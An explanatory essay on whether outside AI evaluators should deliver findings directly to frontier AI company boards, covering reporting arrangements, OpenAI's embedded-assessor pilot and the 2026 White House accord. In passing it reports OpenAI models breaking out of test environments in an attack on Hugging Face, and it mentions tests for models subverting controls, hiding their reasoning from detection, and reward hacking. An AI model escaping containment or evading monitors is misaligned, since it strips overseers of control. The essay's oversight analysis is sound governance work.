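# Whether external AI evaluators should report directly to company boards

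## Outside evaluators, company boards and what reporting directly means

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, let outside organisations, called external evaluators, test those models and, less often, check the companies' safety practices. An evaluator usually deals with management, the executives who run the company day to day, and management decides how much of the result the board of directors hears. Under direct reporting, the evaluator itself delivers its findings, in its own words, to the board or a board committee. Financial auditors already work this way. Direct reporting became a practical question for AI in September 2026, when six companies signed a White House accord that pairs an outside auditor with a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'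 AI development*, 2026).

### Who the evaluators are

Governments run some outside evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. AISI does not certify systems as safe. In an older post on its methods, it described an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and said the science was too young for certification.

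Specialist research organisations do much of the remaining external testing. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. SecureBio tests what models know about virology, and Apollo Research looks for models that scheme or deceive. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists work by all three and the terms for outside assessors. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). It does not call itself an auditor, but *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) counts it as one because OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned it to evaluate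 their models.

Other evaluators are firms for which frontier AI is a new line of business. In September 2026 Anthropic picked Accenture, a consulting firm, for third-party safety evaluations (Chen, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, 2026). Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance, so it has a commercial interest in the question of who audits the AI auditors, which its chief executive, Desai, discusses in *Schellman CEO* (2026).

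Potential evaluators have different strengths. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) compared six types of organisation that could check a frontier company's practices: the Big Four accounting firms, evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, consulting firms, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. They rated the Big Four high on experience of compliance reviews and on handling secrets, but low on knowledge of AI. They rated evaluation firms high on knowledge of AI, but judged them to have no experience of compliance reviews. AI audit firms scored in the middle on both, but poorly on security. These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but the gap between the Big Four and evaluation firms is plausible. One of the researchers' suggestions is to hire one of each to work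 together.

Independence is harder to secure. Companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, so an evaluator has to stay on a company's "good side", in the words of a source quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The field is also small. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face is married to a new board member of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, said the appointment came after the work had ended.

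### Testing a model and reviewing a company

Suppose a company has a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do about them. In it, the company promises not to sell a model that can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. An outside evaluator could run experiments to check whether the model gives that help, which is a model test.

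An outsider could also check whether the company kept its promise: whether staff ran the test on time, the safeguards were in place and the right person signed off. Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review. The reviewer works from organisation charts, internal reports and staff interviews, and a thorough review also draws on the company's code and monitoring systems. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep the risk down if everyone followed it exactly. A company can comply perfectly with a weak framework, or break a strict one while selling a harmless model.

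Model tests also differ in how far they challenge the company's own work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, describes some assessors who re-run or review the developer's tests and others who use their own methods. Some only lend expertise or extra staff during a busy period, which makes them closer to contractors than to a check on the company.

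The vocabulary is unsettled. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general term, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a model or a company, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim. They reserve "audit" for a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by someone qualified to give assurance about them. Frontier AI auditing in this strict sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, and most of the effort went into testing what models could do rather than examining how companies governed the risk.

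Evaluators have since pushed for more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model comes too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally. It also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. It proposes that evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for a first phase of such work with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's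 chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

The people building a model have their own reasons to want test results, which are about the model. But a compliance finding is about whether the company's executives and staff did what they said they would. If it reaches the directors through those executives, the executives are reporting on themselves. There will be more of these findings as evaluators look at procedures as well as models.

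### What a board does and how it learns things

The board of directors oversees management. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, and its members owe legal duties to the company. Some directors may be executives, but independent directors are not, and they have no material tie to the company or its management.

Independent directors work part-time. Most have another career or sit on other boards, and the full board may meet only a few times a year. Directors learn about the company mainly from executives' papers and presentations. This doesn't necessarily reflect bad faith. A director who spent every day inside the company would know far more, but would soon be an executive in all but name. Directors need some distance from management to judge it, and that distance makes them rely on management for the facts.

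Boards manage their workload partly by assigning single subjects, such as executive pay or the accounts, to committees, which are small groups of directors who report back to the rest. A committee can spend an afternoon on something that would get ten minutes at a full meeting. The best known is the audit committee, whose independent directors oversee the accounts and, at companies listed in the United States, have legal power over hiring the financial auditor.

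The relevant board is not always obvious. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI to SpaceX, so the directors responsible for a frontier model may also oversee an advertising or rocket business. OpenAI's non-profit foundation has its own board. Homewood and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect directors, could receive a report similar to the board's.

Many large companies use the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, to decide who checks whom. The first line is the operating teams, who build and sell the product and manage its risks. The second is risk and compliance staff, who advise the operating teams and are supposed to challenge them. Both lines belong to management. The third line is internal audit, a unit of the company that checks its controls and reports to the board, typically to the audit committee. External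 evaluators stand outside all three lines, and Schuett describes outside auditors and supervisors as more independent than even internal audit. In the institute's model, outsiders also give their assurance to the board, so having evaluators report directly to it would fit the model. Schuett's earlier article, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), repeats the criticism that compliance staff may not realise they see only what the operating teams choose to show them. It also cites a 2015 survey in which 75% of internal auditors said their organisation followed the model, but reports finding no high-quality study of whether the model works.

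### Five arrangements

"Reporting to the board" can mean several things, so people who agree that evaluators should do it may want different arrangements. The five arrangements below are listed from least to most direct.

1. Management summarises the findings for the board. Directors read the executives' account of what the evaluator found.
2. Management passes on the full report. The words are the evaluator's, but they arrive when management sends them.
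3. The evaluator sends the full report to the board and to management together.
4. As in Arrangement 3, and directors also meet the evaluator in a private session, with no executive present.
5. As in Arrangement 4, and a board committee appoints the evaluator, pays it and can dismiss it.

Direct reporting begins at Arrangement 3. Under the earlier arrangements, directors hear from the evaluator only if and when an executive allows it. Private sessions also let directors ask questions, including ones they might not want to ask in front of the chief executive. Arrangement 5 changes whom the evaluator has to please to keep the work, because management may still hold the contract under Arrangements 3 and 4.

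Arrangement 5 in its full form suits commercial audit, consulting and security firms. A company's committee cannot appoint or dismiss a government institute such as AISI, or pay an organisation such as METR that refuses the companies' money. For these two, the most direct arrangement available is probably Arrangement 4.

Writers on the subject often leave open who should send the report to the board. Brundage and colleagues want boards and executives to have full, unredacted audit reports, which rules out giving the board only a management summary but does not settle who sends them. Homewood and colleagues write that "the company or reviewer" will generally give the board and management a detailed report, wording that covers both Arrangement 2 and Arrangement 3.

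A company also doesn't have to treat every finding alike. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, counted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of them, fewer than one in five, as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. A company could sensibly summarise a routine benchmark score for its directors and still have the evaluator tell them in person about a broken safety promise. The question is therefore which arrangement a company should use for which findings.

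The argument for direct reporting is that management has reasons to delay, soften or withhold bad news, and directors cannot act on a warning that does not reach them intact. One objection is that directors lack the technical knowledge to understand what an evaluator would tell them. Another is that they would receive so much material that they would miss the important findings. Lawyers also object that directors become easier to sue for failing to act on a warning once there is a record that they received it.

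## How an outside finding reaches the boardroom and where management can change it

Suppose a frontier AI company promises in its safety framework to monitor every test of its most capable models, and an outside evaluator discovers that nobody monitored one of them for three weeks. The process has nine steps, from the choice of that evaluator to the company's response, and management has a say in almost all of them. Direct reporting changes the later steps much more than the earlier ones, where management influences whether the evaluator can make the discovery at all.

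| Step | Who usually decides | Does direct reporting stop management narrowing or softening the finding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Choice of evaluator | Management | No, except under Arrangement 5 |
| 2. Contract and scope | Management and the evaluator, by negotiation | No, except under Arrangement 5 |
| 3. Access | Management | No, but the evaluator can tell directors what management refused |
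| 4. Draft | The evaluator | Hardly: an evaluator that wants more work may soften its own draft |
| 5. Factual check | Management proposes changes, the evaluator accepts or rejects them | Only if directors can see the changes |
| 6. Final report | The evaluator, subject to the company's redactions | Yes, if directors get the unredacted text |
| 7. Summary for directors | Management | Yes |
| 8. Place on the agenda | The chair, usually with the chief executive | Only with a private session |
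| 9. Response | Management proposes, the board approves | No |

### Choosing the evaluator and agreeing the scope

A company first decides whether to bring in an outside evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", and the members judge when that is. Most of the testing that companies cite is their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's abilities and risks, and classed 68% as internal. There were few outside organisations, the same ones worked with different companies, and some received money from developers they were helping to evaluate.

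A company can get a gentle review without corrupting anyone by hiring an organisation that is excellent at testing models but has never checked whether staff follow a procedure. That organisation will probably never ask about the three weeks. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. They write that developers currently grant deeper access through bespoke contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

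An evaluation's scope can unintentionally exclude a finding. OpenAI describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Specific claims are useful because an evaluator can test them, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also recommends building evaluations around developers' claims. But the choice of claims limits what the evaluator tests. For example, an evaluator could confirm the claim "Our monitor detects deceptive behaviour" without checking whether the monitor is switched on.

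The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments, is an example of a problem outside the usual scope of an evaluation. According to Apollo Research, tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. An evaluator hired to run such tests would have had nothing to tell the board about it, even with direct access to every director.

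Arrangement 5, in which a board committee hires and pays the evaluator, does change these first two steps, because the committee can choose the organisation and write the scope. Part-time directors would need advice to do that well, and if management provides it, management regains much of its influence.

### Access, and OpenAI's embedded assessors

Access is the step with the most public evidence, mainly because OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the non-profit research lab Transluce.

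Each organisation has a narrow job. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and he cited a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

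Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Its staff can read the reasoning that models write out before they answer, many transcripts of earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe. They can also use at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff in advance and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

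Critics focused on whom the assessors could talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to speak to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo Research works from a list of pre-approved employees. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing would fail if auditors were simply "hired to do a specific job". OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

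Some of these limits have ordinary explanations. A company with unreleased models and customer data has good reason to vet visitors, and staff may write fewer messages if they think any of them might end up in a report. Still, the limits would make the three unmonitored weeks hard to discover. The most likely evidence would be an engineer's complaint in Slack or a remark from someone who wasn't on the list. Without either, an assessor would have to notice the gap in records that OpenAI had chosen to hand over.

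By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of the assessment. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definitive finding.

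Direct reporting would let an evaluator tell directors what it had asked for and not received, though it would not give the evaluator any more access. That would help because a director can easily mistake a clean report on one part of one model's training for a clean report on the company. Transluce has negotiated a version of this arrangement. It can take a disagreement about access, redactions or other conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. It also plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

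### From the draft to the final report

The evaluator writes the draft, so management's influence at this point is mostly indirect. An evaluator that wants to be rehired next year may choose the milder of two defensible sentences without anyone asking it to. Arrangements 3 and 4 do little to prevent this, since management may still hold the contract. They could make it slightly worse, because a harsh sentence harms an executive more in a report to the board than in a private memo.

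Management then sees the draft and proposes corrections. It should, because evaluators make mistakes, such as running a model with the wrong settings or overlooking a second monitor that was working throughout. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. But it can be hard to tell whether an edit corrects a finding or softens it. For example, "Nobody monitored the model for three weeks" might become "monitoring coverage was incomplete during a transition between systems". Both sentences could be true, but only the first would catch a busy director's attention.

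Arrangement 3 does not solve this. If the report has already been through the factual check, the directors get the milder sentence with the evaluator's authority behind it. The evaluator could protect against this by attaching a list of the changes management asked for, including those the evaluator refused. It could also send directors the draft before the check, but this risks alarming them over findings that turn out to be wrong.

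Management can also weaken a final report by having parts of it redacted. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research cannot publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it some other way, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce may not publish results about the models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about.

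These restrictions limit what the public may read. Most of the reasons for them don't apply to directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. Transluce's agreement accordingly provides for the Safety and Security Committee to receive the complete, unredacted findings. It is unclear from Transluce's announcement who will send them, so the arrangement could be Arrangement 2 or Arrangement 3. The difference matters little if an executive forwards the document the same afternoon, but it matters a great deal if the document waits for the next quarterly meeting and arrives with a covering note. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. After a two-month delay, a finding may describe a system that no longer exists, and management can then correctly tell the directors that it is out of date.

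### What the directors hear

Direct reporting has most of its effect between the final report and the board meeting. Under Arrangement 1, a long report becomes a paragraph in the board papers stating that the evaluator made eleven recommendations, some of them on monitoring, and that management is implementing them. The paragraph is true but omits the three weeks, and its author may well be the executive who was responsible for the monitoring. Under Arrangement 3, the directors can compare it with the evaluator's own account.

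Directors may still not discuss the finding. The chair usually settles the agenda with the chief executive, and they can put a safety report after the budget, with ten minutes left, or in an appendix of papers "for information". A private session at least guarantees the evaluator a hearing, which is the practical reason to prefer Arrangement 4 to Arrangement 3.

The best-known evidence that an AI company's directors missed safety information comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors behind the decision, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had more than once given the directors inaccurate information about the company's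 few formal safety processes, so they had practically no way to know how well those processes worked.

Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. No executive mentioned the test during a long meeting of OpenAI's board. The independent directors found out afterward, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

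Bret Taylor, by then the chair of OpenAI's board, responded to Toner that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman out of concern about product safety or security. His reply doesn't address whether Altman had described the safety processes accurately, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review. However, much of what is public about the directors' knowledge comes from people who had fallen out with Altman. It seems reasonable to believe that the directors lacked important information, but it is less certain how deliberately anyone kept it from them.

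In a more recent case, at OpenAI, there is better evidence of the warnings but none about the board's role. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), published on 29 September, drew on emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed, according to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. Staff also said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the day-to-day security decisions. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company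 takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

The summary describes what executives knew and did, but not what the board knew. The board may have known about the emails or learned of them from the newspaper. The episode is therefore good evidence that executives dismissed a warning, but it doesn't show whether they kept it from the board.

In both cases, the warnings and the missing facts came from OpenAI's own staff and processes, and neither case shows management altering an outside evaluator's report. An evaluator reporting directly to the board would have helped only if it had learned the same things, perhaps from a Slack thread or a worried engineer, and the terms of November 2026 restrict those sources. The cases do make it more plausible that management would soften an evaluator's report, because they suggest that executives with a product to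 release can fail to pass on a warning.

### What the company does about it

After directors receive the report, someone still has to fix the problem. Management normally proposes the remedy, and some boards will understand a warning and still do nothing. Apollo Research makes the same point about embedded evaluators, whose work may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on decisions.

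The Belfer Center's study is the largest attempt to measure this last step. Of the findings it counted, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response to 154 of these (86%). Their test was demanding, because a response counted only if it was a particular mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. Public policy did not make up for the missing company responses, as the researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action for only one.

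The 86% figure does not show that management buried that share of the warnings. A company may fix a flaw quietly because an announcement would tell attackers where to look, or fix it without crediting the outsider who found it. Its directors may have seen the finding and accepted the risk. Every finding in the sample was also public, so directors could have read any of them without going through management. Filtering by management would matter most for reports that are never published, which the study does not cover.

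The figure is better evidence of how little outsiders can learn about what a company did. A board can learn more, but only if it knows what the findings were. It can then ask management for a written response to each serious finding, with a date, and ask the evaluator to test again after the fix.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A warning can fail to reach the directors even when nobody suppresses it. Suppose it has to pass through the head of the safety team, the chief executive's office and whoever writes the board papers, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on intact. The chance that it reaches the directors intact is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so almost half of such warnings would be lost or distorted even though each layer is fairly reliable.

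With a separate line from the evaluator to the board that also works with probability 0.8, the directors miss a warning only if both routes fail. The route through management fails with probability 0.49 and the direct line with probability 0.2. Both fail with probability 0.49 × 0.2, or about 0.10, so the warning arrives about 90% of the time.

That multiplication is valid only if the two routes fail independently, and they often won't. If the factual check weakened a sentence or the evaluator misunderstood the company's records, both routes carry the same flaw. At worst, the route through management fails every time the direct line does. The directors then get 80% of the warnings instead of 90%, which is still far better than 51%.

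Limits on access do more harm. Suppose that a narrow scope and a short list of approved employees let the evaluator find only half of the problems worth reporting. The share that reaches the board then falls from 51% to 26% without a direct line, and from 90% to 45% with one. In this example, a company that gave its evaluators a direct line but limited their access in return would leave its directors slightly less informed than before, because 45% of the problems would reach them instead of 51%.

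### Whether executives would respond by hiding more

Economic theory offers a reason to take that possibility seriously. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (*Journal of Finance*, 2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. The chief executive has information that the board lacks. Sharing it improves the board's advice, which the chief executive welcomes because it makes the company more valuable. But sharing also makes the board a more effective monitor, and the board may then take a decision away from the chief executive, who values control.

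The chief executive therefore weighs better advice against the loss of control. A more independent board will use what it learns to monitor more closely, so the chief executive gives up more control by sharing information with it. Beyond some level of independence, the chief executive prefers to withhold information, and the board ends up knowing less than a friendlier one would. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be better for shareholders. An opponent of direct reporting could similarly argue that directors who meet evaluators without executives present are a stricter board, and that executives will tell them less.

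The argument depends on the chief executive being able to withhold the information. Once an evaluator has made a finding and can send it to the directors, the chief executive can't keep it from them by staying silent, and silence looks bad. An executive who knows that the board will read on Thursday about the three unmonitored weeks has good reason to bring them up on Wednesday, along with a plan. At the later steps, then, a direct line to the board should make management more forthcoming about whatever the evaluator has found.

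The objection is much stronger at the earlier steps. Evaluators depend on the company for access, and an executive who worries about what directors might hear can limit what the evaluator discovers without refusing access outright, for example by shortening the list of approved employees or reading the contract strictly. OpenAI's pilot combines a route to a board committee with narrow access, as the theory would predict. But this is weak evidence, because security and confidentiality would also explain the limits, and one pilot provides no comparison with a company that gave its evaluators no such route.

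Executives might also become more guarded about everything else they tell directors. If directors used evaluators' reports mainly to find fault with executives, executives might stop sharing tentative worries that no evaluator would write down. Adams and Ferreira also compare single boards with two-tier systems, which can separate advice from monitoring. A company could partly copy this separation by having a committee receive the evaluators' reports while the rest of the board concentrates on advice, though committee members would still sit on the full board.

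Evaluators might tell management less. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025) models a financial auditor who can reject a manager's figures but cannot dictate them. In one example, the auditor privately judges the value of an asset and will accept any figure within 1 of that judgement. If the auditor tells the manager that the asset is worth 5, the manager reports 6, so the auditor does better by naming a range. In the model, a more independent auditor, who tolerates less exaggeration, sometimes tells the manager less if the manager has a strong incentive to inflate the figures.

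An AI evaluator faces a similar problem, because a developer that knows exactly which test its model failed can train the model to pass that test without removing the underlying fault. The comparison is loose, because independence in Matsuno's model means losing little by rejecting a report and doesn't concern who receives the evaluator's findings. But engineers need detail to repair a fault, and an evaluator that came to see management as an adversary might withhold some of it. This is a reason to keep management on the distribution list, as Arrangement 3 does.

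The risk that management will restrict the evaluator's access needs a separate remedy. The board could approve the evaluator's scope and access before the work begins, when nobody yet knows what the evaluator will find, and require management to get the board's consent before reducing either. An executive who wanted the evaluator to see less would then have to explain why to the directors.

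## What has been proposed for AI companies and what they have agreed to

Researchers and frontier AI companies now largely agree that directors should hear what outside evaluators find, but they have been much less clear about who should tell them. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that an independent board committee would receive an outside auditor's reports. Neither that accord nor most of the academic proposals specify who delivers the reports, so most of the proposals and promises fall somewhere between Arrangement 2, in which management passes on the full report, and Arrangement 3, in which the evaluator sends it directly to the board.

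### Internal audit as the board's own source

The fullest case for giving directors their own source of information is about internal audit, the unit that checks a company's controls. Schuett describes the directors' position as a principal-agent problem. Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives who act on their behalf run the projects that create it, know more about them, and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

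Schuett proposes a second reporting line to the board. The chief risk officer, an executive, would tell the directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would advise them on how far to trust that assessment. For example, if the chief risk officer reports that a new model would be of little use to someone building a biological weapon, internal audit might add that the engineers who built the model also chose the tests, and that nobody ran the most obvious one. Internal audit staff could also oversee the discussions in which engineers interpret their results, and hear from employees who fear retaliation if they complain to a manager.

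An outside evaluator could do some of this too, but Schuett argued in 2022 that outsiders may lack context, that companies may refuse to show them sensitive material such as ongoing research, and that an audit usually captures a single moment. Schuett therefore wants companies to use external audit to complement internal audit, not replace it.

The snapshot problem has become less serious since then, at least for some evaluators. METR's assignment at OpenAI, for instance, covers a long run of training as well as the finished model. Secrecy is a harder problem. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also list ordinary precautions, such as logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a review room. Lack of context seems to me the most serious of the three,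 though companies cause part of it by limiting which employees an evaluator may talk to.

All three are reasons to doubt how much an outsider can find, but they have little bearing on whom the outsider should tell. An evaluator that saw one model for six weeks can still send its report to the directors, provided the report is clear about how little it covers. Someone could therefore accept everything Schuett wrote about the limits of external audit and still favour Arrangement 3.

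Schuett acknowledges that senior management often finds informal ways to influence internal audit, and cites research on internal auditors in other industries who arrived too late or sided with the managers they were supposed to check. Brundage and colleagues don't regard internal audit as independent enough to give credible assurance on its own. Too few people know both auditing and frontier AI.

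The evidence that internal audit reduces risk is fairly thin. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited and unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. That is encouraging, but managers can perceive less risk without accidents becoming less common, and none of these companies was building frontier AI.

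When Schuett revised the later article in 2024, public information suggested that frontier developers had neither an internal audit function nor a board risk committee. Large technology companies such as Alphabet did have internal auditors, but Schuett thought these teams often neglected AI's risks to society.

In Schuett's model, internal audit can commission an external audit or hire an outside team to attack the company's systems. An evaluator hired this way would work for a unit that answers to the board's audit committee. This is a weaker version of Arrangement 5, in which a board committee appoints and pays the evaluator. It takes the hiring away from the executives whose work is under review, without requiring part-time directors to draft a technical contract.

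The evaluator's own words might still not reach the directors. Schuett wants internal and external reviewers to submit integrated reports where appropriate rather than separate ones, warning that a board can tire of uncoordinated reports. If internal audit writes the integrated report, directors will again be reading someone else's summary, as in Arrangement 1. Internal audit has less reason than an executive to soften the findings, but it may misunderstand them or leave out one that embarrasses internal audit itself. Attaching the evaluator's original report would avoid most of these problems with almost no extra work.

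### Sending directors the evaluator's report

Homewood and colleagues begin with the outside reviewer and leave open whether the reviewer or the company sends the report to the board. They treat directors as one of several audiences, along with senior management, employees, governments and the public, which may be why they say little about how the report reaches the board.

One of their arguments still supports a direct route to the board. They cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about compliance problems they haven't shared with upper management, and they warn that employees who fear retaliation may censor themselves. Engineers have more reason to stay quiet if they know that the chief executive's office will read the report first, and can perhaps guess who said what, than if they know that independent directors will get it at the same time. The effect is probably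 modest, since management also sees the report under Arrangement 3.

Homewood and colleagues are more specific about what a company should do after a bad result. In the weakest of their three approaches, the company holds reviews whenever it likes and delays nothing if the result is bad. In the strongest, it holds a review every 12 months and postpones certain development or release decisions until it complies in the key areas. Directors would then receive the finding while they could still delay those decisions. But an annual review will miss a lot at a company that releases several models a year.

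Brundage and colleagues come closer to specifying what directors should read. Regulators would sometimes get the same full report as the board and executives, while other employees could get a lightly redacted version. The report would state:

- which risks and information the auditor excluded, and whether the company had refused access
- how much assurance the auditor could give
- the conclusions, with any reservations and the reasoning behind them
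- what the company should fix.

They also want a record of how the company responded to the draft, to be included in the final audit record where appropriate. Readers could then see what the company objected to and what the auditor did about it. A director, for example, could see whether management had asked for milder wording during the factual check.

The statement of assurance matters because two reports can both find no problems even though one auditor verified much more than the other. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. The first level corresponds to the best of current practice, and the top two aren't yet feasible. A director who reads in a first-level report that risk is low should understand that the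 auditor has taken much of the company's account on trust.

They suggest that the company publish a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. A board that wants only two pages could ask for the same statement on management's summary. That would improve Arrangement 1 considerably, because an executive would find it hard to reduce three weeks without monitoring to a phrase about recommendations if the evaluator had to sign off on it. Management would still control the timing.

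Brundage and colleagues are more demanding than the five arrangements about who hires the evaluator. They write that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They add that making the fee independent of the result isn't enough, because an auditor may still worry about future work or access. They prefer payment models that avoid direct financial dependence on the company. Even Arrangement 5 doesn't avoid it, because a board committee pays with the company's money.

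Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying on any single client for a material share of revenue. In other fields, the limit is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They concede that it might have to be higher for frontier AI because there are few companies to audit.

Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became standard. But its recommendations would also restrict evaluators, through public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies.

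*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts risk management from older industries to AI, and recommends a board committee dedicated to risk as well as internal and external audit. Evaluators could send their reports to such a committee and contact its chair directly, whereas a report addressed to "the board" may wait until someone prepares the next meeting. An audit committee could also receive the reports, but at a large company it is already busy with the accounts.

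### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, chief executives and President Trump announced the accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not.

The accord has four layers. Each company is to adopt controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team is to have enough authority to make sure models don't break into other systems. An outside auditor is to assess the company. An independent board committee is to receive reports from the internal and external auditors.

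Press accounts differ on what this committee will mainly read. Rugaber and colleagues described directors evaluating the outside auditor's reports. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the committee would review internal progress reports on the company's controls. A committee could do both, but directors who spend much more time on management's reports than on the auditor's will mostly get management's view of the company.

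Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start.

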